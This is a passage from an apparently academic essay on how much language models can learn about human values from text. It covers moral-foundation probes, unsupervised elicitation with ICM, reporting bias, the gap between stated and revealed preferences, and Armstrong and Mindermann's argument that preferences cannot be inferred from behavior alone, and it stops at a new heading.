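Researchers can also study extraction by examining a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a concept can be read from that activity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

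The researchers began with about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each moral foundation, most of them generated by a language model and checked by people. At each layer of a model, they averaged the internal activity for the scenarios about one foundation, such as loyalty, and subtracted the average for scenarios that only broke a social convention. The difference is a direction that should point toward loyalty. They then measured how far Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation lay along that direction.

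All 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations counted as separable, but the threshold was very low, an AUC above 0.55. AUC is the probability that a random post about the foundation scores higher than a random comparison post, so 0.5 is chance. The median AUC across the base models was highest for authority (0.611) and lowest for loyalty (0.562). If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff for authority would classify only about 58% of a balanced set of posts correctly, which corresponds to around 0.02 bits of information per post.

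Even these numbers are favorable, because Yu and colleagues reported the layer with the clearest separation for each combination. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the direction pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers. Loyalty and authority also lay so close together that the models barely distinguished them. A high loyalty score indicates only that a post is about loyalty, not whether people approve of what someone did.

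Probes with more closely matched sentences give better evidence. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) followed OLMo-2 1B, a small base model, through the first 36,000 steps of its training. When two sentences differed in a single loaded word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted", probes could identify the moral one by step 1,000, and their accuracy leveled off near 97%. When the moral meaning depended on how several words combined, probes could do this only from about step 5,000, and their accuracy leveled off near 77%. Single words could not explain this second result, since the probes beat a baseline that used only individual words by 20 points or more, but vocabulary does account for much of what looks like early moral learning.

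*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes for the same five foundations plus liberty in OLMo base models. The six directions the probes found were distinct but partly aligned. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of concepts unrelated to morality. Each probe was trained on only 32 pairs of sentences, written by another language model.

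What the foundations share may be broader than morality. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 models, half of them base models. They found attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that affected whether a model completed a sentence such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". The same heads mattered just as much when the models judged whether an act was unwise or rude, a design was ugly, or a conclusion lacked evidence. On 400 ETHICS scenarios, removing ten of these heads reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

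Given five examples, the models correctly named the standard at stake 81% to 92% of the time. But their verdicts seem to depend mostly on a general distinction between good and bad, which could account for much of a high score on ETHICS. A person who thought that bad manners and cruelty were wrong in the same way would still get most of the commonsense cases right.

### What the questions bring with them

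ICM uses no human answers, but people choose the claims and their wording. A short prompt can't contain thousands of verdicts, so they must come mainly from the model. But the prompt determines which verdicts come out. "Clearly wrong" and "more pleasant" call up different concepts. Alizadeh and colleagues found that even changing "have the right" to "should have the right" lowered the models' error rates on claims about human rights.

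Wen and colleagues tested ICM on generated pairs of poems in which one poem mentioned the sun, and supposed that the user always preferred that one. The prompt referred only to which poem was better, without mentioning this preference. As they expected, ICM did no better than guessing, because neither the prompt nor the corpus contained information about this user's taste.

The method can also settle on the wrong concept when the right one is in the text. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this kind on Llama base models, replacing ICM with a procedure that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. One test used public statements that varied in both truth and political leaning. When prompted to label truth, almost every method, including the ICM substitute,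 produced labels that matched political leaning better. When prompted to label sexual explicitness in news comments, most methods tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better, although the ICM substitute avoided this mistake.

Canavan and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic, because the datasets used in those evaluations had no feature more prominent than the one under study. ETHICS may also lack a more prominent feature, since many of its examples are near-identical pairs that differ in moral status. In ordinary text, whether an act is wrong is mixed up with who did it, which side they were on and how angry the writer was.

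Some of the answers may also have appeared word for word in the training corpus. Hendrycks and colleagues put ETHICS online in 2020, and the Reddit threads behind its longer cases were already public, along with their comments. High scores could therefore partly reflect memorization. Wen and colleagues considered this possibility for their own benchmarks and were somewhat reassured that Llama's base models scored close to chance on plain questions. That is fairly weak evidence against memorization, because a method that brings out hidden knowledge might bring out memorized answers too. Researchers could check whether the answers appear in the training data for OLMo 2, which its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes.

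### Clear cases and hard ones

All these accuracies are for questions on which people in the United States, Canada and Britain mostly agree. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and dropped scenarios on which the workers disagreed. Annotators in India matched the official answers on the commonsense test 93.9% of the time. Mistral, at 96%, therefore matched those answers about as well as people from another country did, at least on cases chosen for being clear.

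Models in 2020 scored much lower on a harder version of the test. Hendrycks and colleagues made this Hard Test by filtering for examples that models could not solve from superficial cues. RoBERTa-large, which had trained on the human answers, fell from 90.4% to 63.4% on commonsense cases, or from about 0.54 bits to 0.05. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 cases on which Reddit users were divided, and found that models were poor at telling these from clear cases, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.69. Current models are far stronger, so these figures are best read as a warning that a high score on the easier version can come partly from superficial cues.

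People often disagree about which of two assistant answers is better, so these comparisons are a less clear-cut test. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on such pairs, taking the majority vote of four people as the right answer. Llama-3.1-70B reached 68.0% accuracy, or about 0.10 bits, after training on ICM's labels, and 65.5% after training on labels from individual people. What the model had learned from text was at least as useful as a single rater's labels, but both accuracies were far below the 96% on commonsense morality.

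They also applied a version of ICM to the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The base model labeled 5,000 pairs of answers by which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and they used these labels to train a reward model. An assistant trained with this reward model scored about as well on average as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. On a direct test of the reward models, however, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average, mostly because it did better on two difficult sets of questions. People still chose the three words that defined a good answer.

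Accuracy has no clear meaning on contested questions, and the best a method could do is signal that a question has no single answer. Canavan and colleagues tested for this by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political claims typical of liberals or conservatives. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims middling scores. With Llama-3.1-70B, every method that was given no answers to the task was about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. They acknowledge that the mixture was artificial, but anyone who used such a method on a moral controversy could get a firm verdict with no sign that people disagree.

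## What do people leave out when they write?

Many of the plain cases in ETHICS, such as one whose narrator feeds expired meat to a neighbor's dog, exist only because Hendrycks and colleagues paid workers to write them. Few people would write about such a case unprompted, since anyone likely to read it already agrees. This is an example of reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. If the bias is strong, web text might contain the least information about the most widely shared values.

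### Counts from a trillion words

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, illustrated the gap with phrase counts that Google had compiled from about a trillion words of web text around 2006:

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

"Breathed," "inhaled" and "exhaled" together appear only 1.88 million times, so taking the counts at face value would suggest that people murder more often than they breathe.

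Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons people leave things out. One comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers try to say as much as the listener needs and no more. People don't write "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because readers can infer the second half. In Shannon's terms, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. If a colleague is on time 19 days out of 20, a report that she was on time today carries 0.07 bits, and a report that she was late carries 4.3.

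The other cause is that people write about what interests them, however rare it is. In 2006 the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet plane crashes come up more than twice as often in the web counts, or about 2,700 times as often per crash.

A reader who knew the size of the bias could correct for it. But the counts combine two unknowns:

reports of lateness / reports of punctuality = (late arrivals / punctual arrivals) × (chance of reporting a late arrival / chance of reporting a punctual one).

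The text mentions late arrivals about 15 times as often as punctual ones. If people are on time 19 times out of 20, they are about 290 times as likely to write about a late arrival as about a punctual one. If they are late half the time, they are only about 15 times as likely. The counts fit both rates of lateness, so the reader needs other evidence to choose between them.

### Norms that nobody needs to state

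Nobody writes about an office where no one steals wallets, but a single theft may lead to an email to the whole staff. Text should therefore contain many more reports of people breaking norms than of people following them, and the norms people follow most reliably should come up least. Gordon and Van Durme's list of things people rarely state includes one of the most basic facts about human values, that people act to get food, possessions or pleasure and to avoid suffering or loss.

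Reporting bias distorts some kinds of information more than others. Word counts are a very poor guide to how people usually behave, but text is a better guide to whether theft is wrong, because people who report a theft usually condemn it, and a few clear statements may be enough. For example, phrases such as "my spleen" and "her spleen" occur only 47,216 times in the web counts, compared with 18.5 million for the same phrases with "eye" or "eyes", but one anatomy textbook is enough to establish that people have spleens. Grice's principle also implies that people will spell out norms for readers who don't know them yet, as they do in parenting advice, employee handbooks and guides for new immigrants.

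Explicit moral talk is rarer than people think. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, asked 581 Americans how much of their daily conversation touched on morality, and the average estimate was 21.5%. They then analyzed 50,961 snippets of speech from 542 people who carried a device that recorded them at random moments. Trained annotators found moral content in 4.7% of the snippets, even counting general words such as "right" and "wrong". A language model trained on hand-labeled examples classified 2.2% of 111,886 private Facebook posts as containing moral content.

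Part of the gap between the estimates and the recordings may come from the different units they use, since a conversation can touch on morality even if most snippets of it do not. The recordings also came from unusual groups, including breast cancer patients and people who had recently separated from their spouses. Atari and colleagues also point out that people have moral thoughts they never voice.

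If 2.2% of a 10-trillion-token corpus were moral talk, that would still be 220 billion tokens, so the amount of moral talk is less of a concern than what it covers. Atari and colleagues suggest that where people expect certain moral behavior, they may talk only about violations and good acts that required unusual sacrifice.

### Outrage and very active users

Public web pages probably contain more moral language than private posts do, because writers who want an audience have a reason to sound indignant. *Morality in the anthropocene* cites research showing that people are more likely to share tweets with moral and emotional words than neutral ones, and that news stories framed in moral terms also get more shares.

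A small number of people also write most of the material. About 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online, according to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026). *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) found that accounts with at least one toxic comment made up 3.1% of commenting accounts but wrote 559 million comments, a third of the total. Most of those comments were harmless, and only 0.8% of all comments on the site were toxic.

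The 3.1% figure depends on a strict definition, which counts a comment as toxic if software predicts that nine out of ten people would find it hateful, aggressive or disrespectful. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data with a threshold of five out of ten, and the share of accounts rose to 33.1%. They also asked Americans to guess the share under the strict definition, and the average guess across three surveys was 41%. In the first survey, people greatly overestimated the number of these accounts but were nearly right about how much of Reddit's content came from them, guessing 38% when the true figure was 33%.

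A language model could easily make the same mistake. Its training gives a thousand comments by one angry user the same weight as a thousand comments of similar length by different users. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* cites several studies in which the heaviest posters held more extreme opinions than the general population. It also describes the "spiral of silence", Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory that people keep quiet about opinions they believe to be unpopular. So a norm may go unmentioned because everyone accepts it or because the people who reject it are afraid to say so.

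### Traces of unstated norms

People often reveal what they take for granted without stating it. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that do this. Their examples are about facts, but it is easy to construct similar ones about norms:

| Kind of sentence | Gordon and Van Durme's example | A parallel about norms |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "Both my legs hurt." (People normally have two legs.) | "I forgot to thank her." (People should thank those who help them.) |
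| Broken expectation | "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." (Dropped glasses often break.) | "He broke my glass and didn't even apologize." (People should apologize for damage.) |
| Unusual gap in time | "I hadn't slept in days." (People sleep at least daily.) | "He hasn't called his mother in a year." (Sons should keep in touch.) |

A writer's surprise shows only what they expected to happen. "He actually paid me back" suggests that borrowers often fail to repay, although the writer surely thinks they should. Words such as "even" and "forgot" help show that something was owed.

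Complaints and excuses provide many such traces. Nautilus' *Maybe I Am the Asshole* describes r/AITA, the Reddit forum with 24 million members that supplied the longer cases in ETHICS. One poster asked whether she was wrong to confront her brother, who had proposed at her graduation dinner after she asked him not to. Other users took her side. She stated no rule, but her question makes sense only to readers who think that guests shouldn't take over someone else's celebration and that people need a good reason to start a family argument.

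These traces reduce the bias without removing it. Gordon and Van Durme note that people still refer to a "plane that crashed" much more often than to a "plane that landed". People also have no reason to complain or make excuses until a norm is broken, or at least strained.

Gordon and Van Durme also propose that people report more of what they value, even when it is unsurprising. News reports of a forest fire mention the people killed and the homes destroyed, but usually not the chipmunks that died. On this view, the distortion is evidence about values, and the millions of mentions of murder partly reflect how much people care about staying alive. This is plausible, but the paper only illustrates the hypothesis and does not test it. Attention is also a crude measure of value. Few people would say that an airline passenger's life matters 2,700 times as much as a motorcyclist's, and celebrities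 get far more coverage than most people think they deserve.

### What models learn from biased text

Early language models corrected reporting bias for only some actions. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to actions with real frequencies from American statistics. The models were more accurate than raw web counts for some common actions that people seldom mention, such as blinking and eating, but less accurate for breathing and thinking. They exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the web counts did. Overall, the models' estimates were further from the real frequencies than the web counts were, with a divergence of 3.08 to 3.77 compared with 2.94 (0 is a perfect match).

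Shwartz and Choi also found that the models they tested made poor use of the traces that broken expectations leave in text. The models had to choose the more likely of two causes or effects of an event, and adding sentences with phrases like "but surprisingly" usually made them less accurate. One such sentence said that a cook had run out of onions, yet for some reason the cook's eyes did not water. A model wrongly ranked it as plausible, apparently because it associated onions with watering eyes and ignored the "not".

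Larger models did much better on one well-studied case, the colors of familiar objects. Writers mention green bananas more often than yellow ones because readers assume that bananas are yellow. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models on 198 objects with one typical color. Choosing the color that occurred most often next to the object's name in Google Books gave the right answer 44% of the time, and small models did no better. After seeing five examples, the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM scored 82% and 81%. These models had learned only from text, so the text contained the information, perhaps in longer passages that counts of neighboring words missed.

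Size has not solved every problem of this kind. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested 35 base models and found that their predictions did not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. People who have to rely on words can also be misled. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites evidence that blind people's beliefs about animal colors reflect the inadequate color information in sighted people's speech.

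More text doesn't help much if nearly everyone leaves out the same thing. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images and their captions. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in a web collection of about two billion used words such as "left of" to describe position. Models trained on these captions stayed close to chance on questions about position, even with more data and larger models. Asking people for the missing information worked much better. Only 2 in 100 captions mentioned something absent from the picture when people were given ordinary instructions, but 52 in 100 did when the instructions requested it. Captions are much narrower than the web as a whole, so the result may not fully apply to language models, but it suggests that a short survey can fill gaps that further crawling would leave open.

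The most direct evidence about unwritten norms comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The study paired 37 behaviors with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, and 555 Americans each rated the appropriateness of 50 pairs on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's predictions differed from the average ratings by a mean of 0.68 points, a smaller error than any participant's. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each more accurate than at least 96% of participants. Few people write about whether one may whistle in an elevator, so the models had apparently inferred many norms that people rarely state.

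The comparison with people favors the models, because they had to predict the average opinion, whereas participants gave their own. All four models had also been through post-training, so text may not fully explain their performance. The results cover only the United States, and *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found weaknesses in how models represent other societies.

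The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All of them overrated kissing at the movies, giving it between 6.1 and 7.5 when people gave it 4.6. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films often show people kissing in cinemas but rarely show those sitting nearby getting annoyed, which would be an example of reporting bias.

Models seem to have more trouble predicting how people respond when someone breaks a norm. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 871 Americans on 450 breaches of everyday norms and put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. People expected a family member or close friend to do nothing in 22% of cases, a coworker or acquaintance in 38%, and a stranger in 60%. The models predicted too much gossip and confrontation, although several predicted more restraint from strangers. When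 asked what observers should do, the models chose less gossip and more confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

Reporting bias would lead us to expect this error, since hardly anyone writes a post about ignoring a stranger's rudeness. Rai and colleagues name training text with too much moral outrage as one possible cause, but post-training that rewards decisive answers or open condemnation could have the same effect. They tested no base models, so their results cannot separate these explanations. A good first step would be to present the same 450 breaches to a base model and to the assistant made from it.

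## Does text show what people choose, or only what they say they value?

People can also give a misleading picture of the values they do write about. Suppose the residents of two towns post on their local forums that they would gladly pay more for free-range eggs, but in one town they buy the cheapest eggs instead. If the forums read alike, nobody could tell from the posts which town buys free-range. Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. Web text consists largely of statements, so a model trained on it might represent people's professed values well but their actual priorities badly.

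### Why economists trust choices

A shopper who buys free-range eggs gives up money she could have spent on something else, whereas writing a forum post costs her nothing. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of which tasks AI models choose, points out that stating a preference has no consequences. It cites economic research going back to 1948 showing that what people say and what they choose differ systematically. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and the wish to make a good impression, while choices reflect the constraints and trade-offs of a real situation.

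As with reporting bias, it may be impossible to tell from the text alone how large the distortion is. In the worst case, people with different priorities all write the same respectable things, so their words carry no information about their priorities.

Web text records what people do as well as what they say they value. Customers review things they bought, newspapers print sales figures, and people on diet forums admit what they ate. People complain about relatives who preach thrift but borrow money. Economists' papers on the gap between stated values and choices are online too. A model could learn from this text that people praise free-range eggs more often than they buy them, and perhaps by how much.

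### Models that expect too much consistency

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested how well models predict people's gambling choices. They used 9,831 problems from an existing dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. For example, a person might choose between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. The gamble's expected value, the sum of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5 × $10 = $5. Someone who maximized expected value would take the gamble, but many people prefer the certain $4.

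Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and four other models to predict what a participant would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, where 1 would be a perfect match. People's real choices correlated only 0.48 with that option. GPT-4o's predictions correlated 0.61 with the real choices, better than expected value alone, so it must have picked up something about how people depart from maximizing expected value. It still greatly overestimated their rationality. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were closer to the human participants' real choices.

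Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o followed expected value much less closely (0.28), but it also predicted people's choices less well (0.48). An analysis of GPT-4 Turbo's quick answers suggested the model sometimes ignored the probabilities.

In a second experiment, the models worked backward from choices to preferences. They read descriptions of 47 choices between groups of candies and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking, and at 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the candies. Earlier research had found that people who do this task treat the chooser as almost perfectly rational. GPT-4o's assumptions about how people choose were therefore closer to people's assumptions about one another than to people's actual behavior.

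Text could easily produce this pattern, because people who write about choices often explain them by giving sensible motives. Liu and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that editing removes mistakes from books and articles before models are trained on them. They tested neither explanation, and their models were assistants that had been through post-training. Their standard of rationality is also narrow, since a person who takes the certain $4 may dislike risk, which is a preference and not a mistake. Either way, the low accuracy of the models' predictions is a problem.

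Simulated people can also be too consistent about politics. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who reported their beliefs about climate change and their support for climate policies, and were scored on environmental action. The researchers gave three models their profiles and had the models predict each score separately. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief and action was just 0.11. The table shows the same correlation among respondents simulated by a GPT model under three prompts.

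| Respondents | Correlation of belief with action | Bits about action in a belief score |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Simulated, basic prompt | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Simulated, with examples of similar people | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Simulated, reasoning from values to beliefs to norms | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The last column gives ½ log₂(1/(1 − r²)), the number of bits that a correlation of r corresponds to if the two scores jointly follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, a researcher who relied on the last prompt would conclude that a belief score carries nearly 70 times as much information about action as it really does. Noise in the action score may explain part of why the link is weak among real people, but the models were supposed to predict that same noisy score.

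Li and Ji tried to fix the problem by telling the model that behavior usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes do. This improved its estimates of how one climate message would affect action, made almost no difference for a second, and made them much worse for a third. Li and Ji also rewrote messages to argue for the opposite conclusion. The model's predictions about attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but its predictions about action did not change consistently. Its predictions apparently reflected the fact that people who hold a belief are more likely to act on it, but not what would get them to act.

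Models can also make people's actions look less consistent with their beliefs than they are. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, had GPT-4.1 play a security game in place of 929 American adults. Each player estimated which of two targets had new protection and then decided whether to attack one. GPT-4.1 almost always attacked the target it had just rated as more likely to be protected. Further training on a small part of the human data, in one version only about 30 people's answers, greatly reduced these contradictions, but the retrained models still failed to reproduce the statistical relationships found in the original study. These models therefore seem to have a general problem reproducing the link between what people believe and what they do.

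### Is the text at fault, or post-training?

All the models in these experiments were assistants. Post-training rewards answers that human raters approve of, so it could teach a model to predict approved behavior instead of common behavior. Comparing base models with the assistants made from them shows how much of the error comes from post-training.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predict what people do in psychology experiments. They used Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. They fed each transcript to a model and recorded the probability it gave to what the participant did next. Base models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families predicted these responses better than their post-trained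 versions did in almost every comparison.

The differences are small. The average loss, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Psychologists usually call a value of 0.2 small. But the loss has grown. For instruction-following Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though Qwen's base models were getting better at predicting people.

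A model's success sets a lower bound on the information in its corpus, so the text must hold more information about behavior than an assistant's answers suggest. Some of this information is not about values. For example, participants in one Psych-201 experiment decided whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, studied decisions that reveal more about what people want. They tested how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. In a persuasion game, a buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, whatever the product's quality. Base models predicted the human decisions better than their post-trained versions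 in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

The base models' advantage depended on the history between the players. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model predicted people's choices better in 61 comparisons and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model did better in 82 and the post-trained model in 4. By then players could punish a stingy offer or reward a fair one. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training makes models worse at predicting such behavior because raters would not endorse much of it. The human participants were playing against language models, mostly without knowing it, so the results may not carry over entirely to games between people.

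Post-trained models did better where the players met only once, winning 57 of 71 comparisons on simple two-player games. They also won 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. These lotteries closely resemble Liu and colleagues' gambles, so post-training alone is probably not why GPT-4o predicted that gamblers would be so rational. Step-by-step reasoning may be a bigger cause. Shapira and colleagues read off each model's probabilities without letting it reason first, whereas GPT-4o followed expected value closely only when it reasoned. A model that reasons through a gamble will naturally calculate the expected value, and may then predict people's choices as if they had calculated it too, though most people don't.

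### How much behavior a text-trained model can predict

In an earlier paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tested how well a model trained only on text predicts people's choices. They used Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people and is a smaller forerunner of Psych-201. The score was the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to what people did. Llama 3.1 70B, without extra training on behavior, scored 0.58. Models that psychologists had built to explain particular kinds of behavior scored 0.56.

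Llama, a general text predictor, therefore predicted people's choices almost as well as theories designed for that purpose. To predict each choice, it could use the participant's earlier choices in the transcript as well as what it had learned from its training corpus.

The researchers then trained Llama on the choices of 90% of the participants, adding new parameters equal to 0.15% of the model's size. The resulting model, Centaur, scored 0.44 on the remaining participants. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, its gain over Llama was about 0.2 bits per choice. Some of the gain carried over to new experiments. Centaur's training had included no game with exactly three options, but on a three-option gambling game it scored 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Llama.

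Like other gains from later training, this one does not show whether the text lacked the information or Llama had already learned it from the text but did not use it.

Models do well at predicting how large groups respond to a message. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated how representative Americans would answer after reading different materials, and the simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects.

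Memorized results can't explain this success, since the correlations stayed high for studies not yet published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended. But GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. The economist Steve Bickley notes that its estimates were about twice the actual size.

Survey experiments mostly record what people say after reading something, so the study is stronger evidence about stated preferences than about choices. Li and Ji measured both. The language models they tested had errors of about 15 to 18 points out of 100 when predicting individual scores for belief and policy support, and 41 to 43 points for action. Much of that difference reflects how hard action is to predict, because simple statistical models fitted to the human data had similar errors. But the language models' errors were about twice as large as the statistical models'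 when predicting how much a message would change people's scores. The human data evidently contained information about the effects of messages that the language models had not learned from text or could not use.

Predicting a particular person is even harder. In the 2026 study, Binz and colleagues placed a short interview before each transcript, giving whatever they knew of the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results. These details improved predictions by a Cohen's d of 0.02 at most, and made them slightly worse for some models. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) similarly reports that "digital twins", AI copies of particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views. These results suggest that knowing a few facts about someone does little to narrow the gap between predicting populations and predicting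 individuals.

### Choices need interpreting too

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the objection's assumption that a machine could learn what people value by observing enough of their choices. They point out that AI researchers often borrow from economics the idea that people act roughly as if they were maximizing some measure of satisfaction. But real people have limited time to think, hold values they cannot compare on one scale, and form many preferences only when they have to choose.

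A man might tell his doctor that he wants to quit smoking but still buy cigarettes every morning. If we judge what he wants only by his choices, he wants to smoke and didn't mean what he told his doctor. He would say that he wants to quit and keeps failing. A complete record of his purchases would not show which account is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this point. They split a person into a reward function R, which says how good each act would be in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those goals into behavior and includes all the person's weaknesses. The observer sees only the behavior π, and has to find a pair that satisfies

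p(R) = π.

Many pairs do. Four of them for the smoker are:

| Explanation | His goals | How he acts on them |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Smoking is good | He always picks the best act |
| Anti-greedy | Smoking is bad | He always picks the worst act |
| Indifferent | Nothing matters | He would smoke whatever his goals were |
| Common sense | Health matters more than the pleasure of smoking | He chooses sensibly but gives in to cravings |

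All four explanations predict the same purchases. Watching him in other situations would not help, because the first three can fit anything he does. If he gives money to his sister, the observer can extend the greedy explanation by saying he wanted to give it, and the anti-greedy one by saying he wanted to keep it. Any goals are compatible with any behavior if the observer is free to choose the planner.

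Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as with K(v) earlier, and found that preferring simplicity favors the wrong explanations. Any pair that explains the behavior can generate it, so the pair's description can't be much shorter than the behavior's. The three odd explanations are almost as short as this limit allows. The greedy one, for example, needs only the record of what the man does and a brief rule that gives 1 point to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. The common-sense explanation has to describe his goals and his weaknesses separately, which probably makes it longer.

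Each sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the behavior equally well. If all the man's goals are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever goals it receives, his behavior stays the same, and the description grows by only a few bits. A machine that guessed wrong could therefore work against everything he wants. Parts of the argument are informal, because someone could design a programming language in which the common-sense explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would not happen in a reasonable language.

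They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which no amount of observed behavior can supply. One example is the assumption that people with a craving sometimes act against their own goals. They compare the result with David Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

Models can make unjustified inferences from much simpler choices. In an experiment from *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT-4o was told that people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, amounts in two different currencies. In every query, it inferred that people preferred Tenits as a currency, but they may only have wanted the larger number.

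### What text can add to a record of choices

Armstrong and Mindermann observed that people often judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, so they must share normative assumptions. They did not discuss language models, but text is full of such judgments. Smokers write about trying to quit, advice columnists tell readers they are fooling themselves, and novelists describe characters who ruin what they love. The smoker's purchases fit all four explanations, but thousands of accounts by other smokers make the common-sense one far more believable than the anti-greedy one.

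Text also provides context for interpreting what people do. A goalkeeper who lets the ball roll past him has probably made a mistake if he is playing in a cup final, but probably did it on purpose if he is in the garden and his six-year-old took the shot. The movement would look much the same on video, but anyone who has read about cup finals, or about parents and children, knows what people in each situation usually want.

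Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's inferences closely matched people's, which suggests that models can learn to infer motives from choices in this way. But their experiment only covered simple choices between candies or shocks. Matching people is also a drawback if people overestimate how rational others are, because a model that reasons like people will make the same mistake and may treat a careless purchase as a considered preference.

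The impossibility result still partly applies to text, because writing is itself a kind of behavior. Under the anti-greedy explanation, a man who writes "I want to quit" could really want to smoke and always say the opposite of what he wants. A reader can rule this out only by assuming that people are often sincere about their goals and sometimes right about their own mistakes. This assumption has to come from outside the text, but it is short, applies to almost everybody, and makes a huge number of sentences usable as evidence. Specifying each person's goals and weaknesses by hand would be far more work.

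The assumption can also fail. A landlord may write warmly about his tenants and never repair their heating, and in that case his choices are better evidence of what he values. A tenant's account would be better still, because it could cover both what he promised and what he did.

### Telling an AI agent what to want

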